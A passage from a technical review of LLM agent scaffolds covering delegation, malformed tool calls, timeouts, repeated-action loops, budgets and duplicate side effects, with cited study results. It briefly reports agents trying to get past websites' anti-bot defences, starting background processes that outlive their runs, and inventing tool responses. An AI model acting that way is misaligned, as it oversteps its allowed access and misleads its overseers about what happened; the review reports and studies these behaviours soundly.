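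Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates between agents. On questions that combine facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

A study by Żywot and colleagues shows why the source of a gain matters. They compared single agents with an orchestrator and three sub-agents that searched the web, ran code and read files. All the agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the planning model could write out its reasoning first.

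| System | GAIA (general-assistant questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 8 billion parameters | 21.8 | 40.0 |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents, 8 billion parameters each | 23.0 | 55.0 |
| Single agent, 32 billion parameters | 23.0 | 45.0 |

The paper's main argument for delegation is that the team of small agents matched a model four times the size on GAIA and beat it on AIME. But a single small agent scored only 1.2 points lower on GAIA, a difference of two questions out of 165.

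The larger gain in mathematics didn't come from delegation, since the orchestrator never called a tool on these problems and so no sub-agent took part. The scaffold also gave the orchestrator a structured memory, a short record of its plan and earlier steps that replaced the full history. Without that memory, its score fell from 55.0 to 36.7 per cent, below the single agent's.

The same memory explains much of the team's speed. Without written reasoning, the small team averaged 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 21.8 for the small single agent, even though the team called the model more often. The single agent had to reread every tool result in full, but compaction could also have prevented that.

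### What happens across different kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and total budget. Only one kind has an orchestrator and sub-agents that don't communicate directly with each other. The average success rates for that kind of team appear below.

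| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator and sub-agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
| Software bugs | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

The financial tasks divide naturally into separate parts. In one example, a sub-agent researched news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects one after another and explored each less thoroughly.

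Crafting an object in *Minecraft* takes a few steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team of agents assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although any agent could have done either instantly. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used part of their shared budget.

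Using a team changed results by an average of −0.3 per cent across all four kinds of team and all six sets of tasks. The results for software and command-line tasks are the least certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each type in each arrangement.

Kim and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The idea is plausible, because a strong single agent leaves less to improve, but the evidence for the exact figure is weak. The figure depends on a statistical relationship that is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same set of tasks. The table also has clear exceptions. Single agents scored well below 45 per cent on both web research and command-line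 tasks, yet the orchestrator and its sub-agents barely helped with one and did worse on the other.

The study also reports that agents working independently amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination problems cause within a run, not the increase in wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks overall, independent agents on 63.0 per cent and teams with an orchestrator on 53.7 per cent.

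Findings differ on which agent should be the strongest. Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered once the orchestrator reasoned before acting. An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0 per cent on GAIA with the smallest sub-agents and 23.6 per cent with the largest. In web research, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that a team did better with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse.

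The difference may come from how much the sub-agents have to do. In Żywot and colleagues' system, each sub-agent handled a narrow request in a single call, so the orchestrator made most of the difficult decisions. The sub-agents in the web research tasks carried out longer investigations of their own. *Gaia2* (2026), where sub-agents operate apps for a main agent, suggests that both roles can matter. Replacing Llama 4 Maverick with Claude in the sub-agents raised scores whichever of the two models was the main agent. With Claude sub-agents, the agents solved 16.2 per cent of tasks when Llama was the main agent and 29.3 per cent when Claude was.

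### When delegation is worthwhile

A simple calculation shows what a team has to gain to make up for its hand-offs. Let *a* be the chance that a single agent gets an item right. For a delegated item, let *q* be the chance that the request keeps its meaning, *s* the chance that the sub-agent then finds the answer, *r* the chance that its report conveys the answer correctly, and *u* the chance that the orchestrator uses it. If a failure at any step spoils the item, then

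accuracy with delegation = q × s × r × u

and delegation helps only if

s > a / (q × r × u)

Suppose, using invented values, that *q* is 0.95, *r* is 0.98 and *u* is 0.99, so their product is about 0.92. If a single agent is right 75 per cent of the time, the sub-agent has to be right more than 81 per cent of the time for delegation to do better. Even a perfect sub-agent can't match a single agent that is right 95 per cent of the time. An orchestrator can sometimes repair a failed hand-off with a second request, but the formula still explains why delegating could only lower the accuracy of GPT-5, which got every older growth rate right as a single agent.

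The sub-agent therefore needs an advantage over a single agent, and dividing a task into independent parts isn't enough to provide one. The growth-rate questions divide as neatly as the financial tasks, but each part takes only a search or two, so a separate history saves little. Reading a set of company filings involves far more text and more decisions about where to look. Delegation is most likely to help when each part needs that much work and a single agent often does it badly. Qwen's results fit this pattern. Its single-agent accuracy was below 0.40 on newer Nobel questions and on both sets of growth rates, and forced delegation improved all three.

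Each part must also make sense outside the original conversation. A request for the release year of a named novel is complete, but a title alone is not, and an orchestrator that doesn't recognise the title may guess the missing details. Work that depends on many earlier decisions is harder still to hand over, because the request has to include every decision that matters. A short result that is easy to check, such as a figure with its source, also helps, because the orchestrator can catch a wrong report without repeating the search.

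For four countries, a capable single agent is usually the better choice. Delegation could work better for forty, because the pages for the first thirty would take up much of a single agent's history while it searched for the rest. Stojanovska and colleagues used at most five items per question, so their results don't show how long a list has to be before delegation works better.

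## Malformed answers and tool calls

Hand-offs, web searches and file edits all begin as text that the model writes and the scaffold has to parse. An agent's output therefore has to be parseable on every turn, while direct inference requires this only of the final answer.

### From text to a completed call

Suppose an agent working on the growth-rate question needs a figure for Kenya. Its scaffold offers a search tool with two arguments: a query, which must be text, and a maximum number of results, which must be a whole number. A correct call could look like this:

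```
{"tool": "search",
 "arguments": {"query": "Kenya real GDP growth 2025", "max_results": 5}}
```

A parser first turns this text into structured data, which works only if every bracket and quotation mark is in place. The scaffold then checks the data against the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. If the call passes, the scaffold runs the tool.

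| Problem | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | `{"tool": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Kenya real GDP growth 2025"` | The parser, because two closing brackets are missing |
| Nonexistent tool | `{"tool": "get_gdp", "arguments": {"country": "Kenya"}}` | A check against the list of tools |
| Wrong argument name | `"q"` instead of `"query"` | The schema check |
| Wrong argument type | `"max_results": "five"` | The schema check |
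| Valid call with a wrong value | `"query": "Kenya nominal GDP growth 2025"` | Nothing |

The first four are format violations. The fifth can do more harm because the call is correctly formatted, so the tool returns a normal result for the wrong request. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a model that had to schedule a 30-minute meeting. Its call had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

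A model can also leave out the call, which *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) counts as a separate kind of format error. For example, the model may write that it will search for Kenya but then stop without making the call, and a simple scaffold would treat that sentence as the final answer.

Whether a call counts as malformed sometimes depends on the scaffold. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that put "True" in quotation marks where the tool required a true-or-false value. A strict scaffold rejects that call, while a lenient one converts the value and continues.

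*ToolScan* sorted tool-use errors into seven types and tested models on 150 requests. The table shows two of those models' scores by error type, where 1 means no errors of that type.

| Error type | What could catch it | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | The parser | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Nonexistent function | The list of tools | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Wrong argument name | The schema check | 0.94 | 0.81 |
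| Wrong argument type | The schema check | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Wrong argument value | The schema check, but only if a required argument is missing | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Repeated call | A comparison with earlier calls | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Too few calls | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Mixtral's output was almost always parseable but often had the wrong types or values, so counting only parser errors would have made it look nearly as good as GPT-4. These models are now old, but *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still consistently produced wrong types and values.

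### Why loops multiply the risk

If every turn has the same chance *p* of a format violation, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, a run of 50 turns has a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one. If the scaffold allows one retry per turn, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, a turn fails only when both attempts do. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Over 50 turns, the chance of an unrepaired violation falls to about 0.5 per cent.

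Error rates vary widely between models. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which tested travel-planning agents, found that between 3.0 and 7.4 per cent of the Ministral3 models' parseable calls broke the tool's schema, compared with between 33 and 49 per cent for the Llama models. Even at 3 per cent, an agent making 50 calls would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one violation if errors were independent.

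In practice, errors are correlated. A model that gets an argument's name wrong once will probably do so again, because it is working from the same tool description. The failed call also stays in the history, where the model may copy it. Some tasks also need more complicated calls than others, so errors are concentrated in the runs for those tasks.

Errors clustered in this way in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents negotiating with each other. The study logged 496 errors of various kinds in 950 games. If the errors had occurred independently and at the same rate in every game, about 41 per cent of games would have had at least one, but only 29.4 per cent did. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

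When violations cluster, fewer runs contain one than the formula predicts, but retries also repair fewer of them. *PruneTIR* (2026), which studied models that use tools while reasoning, found that if a model didn't fix a bad call within a few turns, it usually couldn't fix it even with many more.

A format error also doesn't necessarily end a run. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, made at least one format error in 1,351 of 1,503 runs and later produced a valid call in all 1,351. Some of those runs may still have failed, but counting every run with a malformed call would greatly overstate how many ended because of one.

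### How often format errors cause failures

Format errors do the most damage when a whole team of agents depends on one piece of text. AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, first has a model list a set number of agents to recruit, in a specific format. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined AgentVerse's errors when it ran on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Format errors, which left the system without a final answer, made up 52.89 per cent of all errors on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 57.44 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rest were wrong answers. The figures for a third test, GPQA, add up to 102 per cent, so at least one must be wrong.

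These are shares of failures, not of attempts, and they come from a case that Huang and colleagues chose because its results were unusually poor. AgentVerse did badly on MMLU-Pro with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, but not with the larger ones. A model seems to need a certain level of ability to use the recruiting format.

A system can also do all its work correctly but fail because of the form of its final answer, as can happen with direct inference. On MATH, AgentVerse running on Llama-3.3-70B scored 79.0 per cent when a language model judged its answers and 25.6 per cent under a fixed matching rule. The language-model graders in the study agreed with human judgements more than 98 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the best fixed rule. Most of the drop therefore probably came from correct answers that the rule failed to match.

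Stronger models make fewer format errors, but long runs give them many chances to make one. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on software tasks that involve connecting several services, and attributed 12 per cent of failures to problems with execution, mostly malformed tool calls. Grok 4 was an exception, with malformed calls in 25 per cent of its failed runs. Those runs averaged 59 turns, so an independent chance of only about 0.5 per cent per turn would produce that rate.

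More detailed prompts can also increase the number of rejected calls. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. The study varied two additions to the prompt: instructions for using each service, and ten general rules, such as processing every item, not just the first few. The table shows the average number of errors per run. HTTP 400 is the code a web service returns when it rejects a request as invalid.

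| Added to the prompt | HTTP 400 errors | Validation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Service instructions | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| General rules | 2.37 | 1.63 |
| Both | 1.46 | 1.19 |

*ClawsBench* suggests that richer prompts lead agents to attempt more ambitious calls, and the other results support this. With neither addition, between 39 and 65 per cent of runs ended within three steps, so those agents had few chances to send a bad request. In one scaffold, using both additions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average number of tool calls from 2.3 to 11.8 and its success rate from 0 to 56 per cent. Rejected calls can therefore increase even when an agent performs much better.

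Agents without the service instructions also made up more than a thousand commands, which the command-line program probably rejected before any request reached the service. The low figures in the first row therefore don't mean that the calls were sound. Only five of the eleven combinations of model and scaffold ran under all four conditions, so the rows cover different mixes of models and can't show exactly how much each addition contributed.

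### Native function calling

In native function calling, the developer sends the tool descriptions separately from the prompt, and the model writes its calls in a format it learned in training. The provider's software then extracts each call and passes it to the scaffold as structured data. Alternatively, the developer can describe the tools and the call format in the prompt and have the scaffold search the model's text for calls.

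Native calling can make a large difference. In *MCPVerse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.4 with native calling and 15.1 when the prompt described the tools instead. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the format Claude was trained on, which often led Claude to invent a tool's response instead of waiting for the real one. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 52.1 to 41.4, and with a small set of tools it lost less than two points.

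Other tests disagree, even about the same model. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B used up its allowance of calls in 61 per cent of its runs on table questions without native calling, but in only 8 per cent with it. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), however, found that Llama-3.1-8B chose and filled in calls more accurately when the prompt simply listed the functions. Both results can be true, since a model may finish more of its runs and still make worse individual calls.

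Requiring JSON may itself cause some tool-call errors. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) had models request tools in ordinary language instead. Across ten models, tool-call accuracy rose from 69.1 to 87.5 per cent, and open-weight models gained more than closed ones. Developers using a smaller open model therefore have good reason to test both methods.

### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained generation prevents format violations as the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. After `"max_results":`, for instance, the model can write a digit but not a word. Unless an output limit cuts the text off, the result always parses and fits the schema. But if the schema allows any whole number, the model can still write 500 instead of 5.

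Constrained generation therefore improves the correctness of tool calls less than their validity. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. For Qwen3-8B, constrained generation raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models in the study already produced only valid calls, and the constraint did not improve their accuracy.

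With very small models, the constraint can make answers worse. Ray tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Enforcing a schema raised valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 per cent but cut correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable by software fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent, because many of the correct answers given without the constraint were in broken JSON.

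The result was clearer in the calendar test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid calls for all 200 requests with or without the constraint. With the constraint, however, correct calls fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent, and in 102 of the 104 failures the only mistake was the meeting's length.

Larger models lose much less accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The open-weight models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they first answered freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second call. *Thinking Before Constraining*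 (2026) describes a similar method that needs only one call, because it applies the schema only after the model writes a particular token.

Constrained generation can also change whether a model uses a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted the output of small Qwen3 models to the names of ten tools and the word "None". The models chose the right tool more often when they needed one. But when no tool was suitable, they correctly answered "None" less often in four of six combinations of model and language, with drops of up to 29.5 percentage points. An agent with this weakness might keep searching after it has all four growth rates.

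Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open-weight models stopped calling tools when the final answer's schema was applied to every turn. These models begin a tool call with a tag that the schema doesn't allow, so the software blocks it. The agent then returns a correctly formatted answer without having looked anything up, which would count as a success in a completion rate. The remedy is to let the model finish using its tools and apply the schema only to the final answer.

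### Returning the error to the model

A scaffold can also send the error back to the model and let it try again. In the negotiation games, scaffolds allowed up to three retries after malformed JSON. The three main models made such errors in 4.7 to 7.3 per cent of rounds and recovered every time.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how much the wording of an error message matters. They replaced one correct call in a task with a faulty one, returned an error message, and checked whether the agent still completed the turn correctly. The table shows the average recovery rate for five recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

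| Fault | "Operation failed" | Cause stated | Cause and a specific next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing argument | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 |

For the first three faults, the wording hardly mattered, because the mistake was visible in the call itself. If 80 per cent of violations were repaired this way, the 50-turn example would have a 9.5 per cent chance of an unrepaired violation, compared with 0.5 per cent under independent retries. But the researchers planted these faults, and a mistake that comes from a model's own misunderstanding may be harder for it to correct.

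If a fault lies outside the call itself, the error message can stop an agent that could otherwise recover. When the message for an expired login also suggested a terminal command, which the agents could not run, the average recovery rate fell from 82 to 45 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 75 to 6 per cent, although it had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. The average returned to 82 per cent when a model deleted such suggestions before the agents saw the message.

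Telling an agent to fix a call can also cause problems when the situation has changed. In *GPTNT* (2026), agents work together to defuse a bomb in a video game while a timer runs. When an error message told an agent to produce a valid action, the agent tended to repeat its old action even though the game had changed. The scaffold therefore reports the error as having occurred on the previous turn and lets the agent decide what to do next.

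Every repair takes another call to the model and makes the history longer. *PruneTIR* describes agents that kept trying to fix a bad tool call until they reached their turn limit without giving an answer. A scaffold can avoid this by allowing only a few attempts at the same tool call, then prompting the model to try another approach or answer with the information it has.

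## Timeouts, step limits and repeated actions

A stuck agent can keep calling its model and tools indefinitely, so scaffolds limit how long it may run. If the scaffold simply stops the agent at the limit, the run ends without an answer. When several limits apply, the first one a stuck agent reaches determines which kind of failure appears in the results.

### Limits on time, turns and money

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
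|---|---|---|
| Time per model call | A provider that has stopped responding | A run with many quick calls |
| Time per tool call | A command or web page that hangs | Quick calls that achieve nothing |
| Time for the whole run | Any run that goes on too long | Heavy spending within the time allowed |
| Number of turns | An agent that keeps acting without finishing | A single very slow or expensive turn |
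| Tokens | Long histories and long outputs | Time spent waiting for tools |
| Money | Heavy use of expensive models | A slow but cheap run |

Several limits often apply at once. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each shell command has a default limit of 120 seconds, which the agent can raise. The whole run also has a time budget and a token budget. The agent can check both, and the scaffold stops the run when either is used up.

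A turn limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit, because the cost of a turn varies so much. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave agents a cap of about half a cent and tested how well different mechanisms enforced it. With only a turn limit, the overshoot reached 1,395 per cent of the cap. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better, but they still let one call exceed the cap before blocking the next. To prevent that, the scaffold has to estimate the cost of each call in advance and block any call the budget can't cover.

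A spending limit is harder to enforce when sub-agents share it. If two of them check the budget at the same moment, each may find enough money for its own call, and together they overspend. In Khan's test of this situation, sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs with a simple counter, but never with a counter that let only one sub-agent at a time check and update the budget.

### How a run's time adds up

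When a model answers in one pass, the time taken depends mostly on how much it writes. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this is no longer true of agents, because their tools take time too. With waiting included, the duration of a run is

T = Σ (mᵢ + dᵢ + wᵢ)

where, for each turn *i*, *m* is the time the model takes, *d* is the time the tool takes and *w* is any waiting, such as a pause after a provider refuses a call for exceeding its rate limit. Every retry adds to the total. So does every summary the model writes during compaction, which can push a run past its time limit.

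Suppose a single agent answers the growth-rate question with nine model calls of 10 seconds and eight tool calls of 3 seconds. The run takes 114 seconds. Now suppose one website hangs, and the scaffold makes three attempts, waiting 120 seconds on each and pausing for 10 seconds between them. That tool call takes 380 seconds instead of 3, and the run takes 491. A five-minute limit would stop the run, even though the model calls take only 90 seconds in total.

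A faster model can produce slower runs. Armin Catovic, an engineer at Funnel, describes such a case in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026). Funnel randomly assigned tasks on its internal data platform to one of two models. GLM-5.2 averaged 7.8 seconds per model call and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 18.1. But GLM made 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and its tasks took 14 per cent longer. If each tool call followed one model call, an average tool time of about 12 seconds would produce that difference.

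The next table shows four ways the same loop can end. An agent repeats one search until something stops it. Each turn takes 30 seconds and adds 4,000 tokens to a prompt that starts at 10,000. Input costs $10 per million tokens, with no caching.

| Limit | When the run stops | Recorded ending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes for the whole run | After turn 20 | Timeout |
| $20 for input | On turn 30 | Budget used up |
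| 40 turns | After turn 40 | Step limit |
| 200,000-token window, with 16,000 reserved | On turn 45 | Context overflow |

If all four limits apply, the results show only a timeout. Raising the time limit to an hour would make the same behaviour count as a budget failure. A difference in timeout rates between two scaffolds may therefore reflect only their settings.

How unfinished work is scored also matters. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds and records a timeout for any run that exceeds its limit, even if the agent has already saved a file of predictions. In the Django study, by contrast, SWE-agent submitted unfinished work as an ordinary answer.

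### Timeouts on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how runs end. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on 144 real websites. Every model used the same scaffold and had 30 minutes per task. Software blocked the final request, so the agents didn't place any orders.

| Model | Timed out | Median tool calls | Median duration | Tasks completed |
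|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 63 | 577 s | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4 | 196 s | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5.2% | 37 | 621 s | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.2% | 16 | 456 s | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.5% | 60 | 720 s | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.0% | 61 | 593 s | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 39 | 931 s | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 48.4% | 61 | 1,734 s | 24.2% |

The timeout column counts runs that reached 30 minutes without completing the task. A separate count of stop reasons gives 69 timeouts for GLM-5, or 45 per cent, so its timeout rate depends on the counting method.

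An agent that gives up early will have a low timeout rate however unreliable it is, because a timeout requires it to keep working for half an hour. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both had few timeouts, but they completed the fewest tasks. GPT-5.4 rarely timed out because it usually stopped early. Its median run had only four tool calls, and in 85 of its 153 runs the agent program exited before the limit. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 131 runs ended because the agent had stopped doing anything.

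A high timeout rate can likewise reflect a slow model instead of a stuck one. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 made almost the same median number of tool calls, but GLM-5's median run took three times as long. A turn limit would have affected the two models much more equally. GLM-5 also completed 37 of the 79 tasks on which it didn't time out, or 47 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. It might not have done as well on the other 74 with more time, because those tasks may have been harder.

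Many of the longest runs weren't making progress. Among runs that got under way, Sonnet made a median of 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. In many failed runs, the agent repeatedly tried to get past a website's defences against bots, reread the page or tried to reach the final submission step. People took a median of under four and a half minutes to do the same tasks.

### Whether a larger limit helps

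More time or turns can help an agent that is still making progress, as the larger step limit did for SWE-agent-LM-32B on the Django tasks, but extra time does little for an agent that keeps repeating the same actions.

In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on data-science tasks in four scaffolds with quite different limits. DA-Agent allowed 80 steps of up to one minute each, and Smolagents allowed 40 steps of up to five minutes each. Claude Code and Codex had an hour per task and adjusted the time for each step.

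They then reran tasks that had failed because of a limit, using higher limits. Raising the limits on total steps and running time didn't significantly improve scores and merely prolonged unproductive loops. More time per step didn't significantly help either, and sometimes led agents to a worse approach. The test covered at most ten failed tasks at a time, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. In any case, fewer than 0.6 per cent of tasks exceeded the limits on total steps or running time.

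A time limit on each step can lead to a poor answer even when the run finishes normally. DA-Agent's one-minute limit sometimes cut off the training of a statistical model, and the agent had to use a simpler one. Better design can sometimes prevent timeouts without a longer limit. On marketing tasks, which often used a file of about a gigabyte, many agents reloaded the data at every step and ran out of time. Smolagents, which keeps data in memory between steps, did best on those tasks.

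Agents may also pace themselves according to the stated time limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, varied the limit in Claude Opus 5.5's instructions while keeping the task and tools the same. Opus stopped sooner when the stated limit was four hours, often after about an hour on an aircraft-design task. No run reached its limit, so only the stated number could have made the difference. Some agents on the aircraft task also kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

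*AgentTime* (2026) examines whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, and notes that they still fail even when given timestamps. A scaffold therefore has to enforce the time limit.

### Loops and how to detect them

GLM-5.2 executed the same database query 113 times in one run at Funnel and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of any result. The query succeeded every time, so the scaffold had no error to catch. At GLM's average speed, the model calls for 254 repetitions would take about 33 minutes.

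Catovic blames the scaffold as much as the model. Some of the agent's saved instructions named tables that didn't exist, and nothing in the scaffold guarded against repeated calls. Opus handled most of these faults. Catovic advises developers to label previews clearly, detect repeated calls and set a budget for each run.

The simplest detector steps in after a set number of identical calls, such as three. It would have caught the repeated query, but it can also interrupt useful work. A programming agent may need to run the same test after every edit, and an agent waiting for a long job may need to check its status many times. A better rule counts a repetition only if the result is also the same and the agent has changed nothing in between. Status checks would still need an exception, such as a maximum waiting time.

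An agent can also loop without repeating a call exactly. In *ClawBench*, Gemini 3 Flash had to create a poll on the scheduling website Doodle. Its calls had an invalid value in one field, but instead of fixing that field, the model kept adding the word "Inner" to another. It did this about 108 times and received the same error each time until the run timed out, so the underlying cause of the timeout was a format violation. A detector could have caught this loop by counting identical errors, but not by looking for identical calls.

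Researchers sometimes look for repeated sequences of actions instead of repeated single calls. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which an agent must open a mechanical puzzle box, defines a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69. The agents eventually escaped their loops, but often with too few moves left to solve the puzzle. Part of the correlation may arise because an agent that doesn't understand the puzzle is more likely both to loop and to fail.

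Some loops can run forever because a developer left out the limit or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them. The most common was a retry with no maximum. In one project, the program prompts the model for a plan and prompts it again whenever it can't parse the reply, so it never stops if the model never produces a plan it can parse. The 68 faults are places in the code where an endless loop could occur, and the researchers did not observe these loops in use. Two other methods found seven more faults that the search had missed.

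Agent frameworks usually offer a limit, but it helps only if it covers the whole loop. A limit of three attempts inside a tool does little if the scaffold calls that tool again after every failure. If the tool, the scaffold and the orchestrator each allow three attempts, one request can lead to 27 attempts.

Such faults can be expensive. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent, from 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. A wider collection also includes missing features and requests for spending controls, and its largest group concerned retry loops. One user reported losing about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when Claude Code repeatedly compacted its history. Khan searched for projects with this kind of problem, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

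A limit on the agent may not stop everything the agent has started. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. In response to harmless requests, they readily started background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can continue after the agent's run ends unless the scaffold tracks it and shuts it down.

### What a scaffold can do at a limit

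Many scaffolds only report an error when an agent reaches its step limit. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises *MaxTurnsExceeded*. Khan quotes one of its maintainers on the lack of a more graceful response: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

Suppose an agent has found figures for three countries when its time runs out. The scaffold has several ways to continue.

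| Response | Result in the growth-rate task | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer | Three figures from web pages and a guess for the fourth | The guess looks as reliable as the rest |
| Resume from a checkpoint | The agent continues with the fourth country | It may go back into the same loop |
| Retry from the start | The agent looks up all four countries again | It pays twice and may meet the same obstacle |
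| Fall back to direct inference | The model gives all four figures from memory | It ignores the three figures already found |

Forcing an answer makes sense when a partial answer is useful. The scaffold has to request the answer slightly before the limit, because the answer needs its own model call. It should also let the model leave a figure blank, or the model may invent one to complete the format.

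A fresh attempt works best against temporary faults, such as a brief server failure. If a website blocks all automated visitors, the second attempt will probably fail too. Falling back to direct inference avoids the website, but it helps only with questions the model can answer without tools.

A checkpoint is a saved record that lets the scaffold resume a run. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides a task into stages and checks each completed stage against the actual records, such as an order in a shop's database. When a stage exceeds its token budget or stops making progress, the system restarts from the last confirmed state. All recoveries share one budget that never refills, so the system can't keep restarting forever.

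They tested this on customer-service and similar tasks, while deliberately causing three kinds of trouble. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

| Trouble | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the history | 58 | 21 |
| Oversized tool results | 64 | 23 |
| Repeated tool errors | 55 | 31 |

These gains partly make up for the harm from the system's own limits. Without recovery, a stage that exceeds its budget is lost, even if the agent would have finished it with a few more tokens. An agent with the same task plan and none of these budgets succeeded about as often as the full system in most of the tests. Recovery therefore let Chen and colleagues set tight limits without losing many tasks, but it didn't make the agent much more capable than one without limits.

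### Repeating an action that already took effect

Retrying a search is usually harmless, but retrying a payment may charge the customer twice. The danger is greatest after a timeout, because the agent may not know whether the request never arrived, is still on its way, or was carried out but the reply got lost.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as payments, email and social media. A hidden record tracked which actions had taken effect. The instructions normally told agents to do everything exactly once.

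When the action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the strongest models almost always checked before they tried again. They duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for weaker models. But when the first request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated it in 56 per cent of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both took effect.

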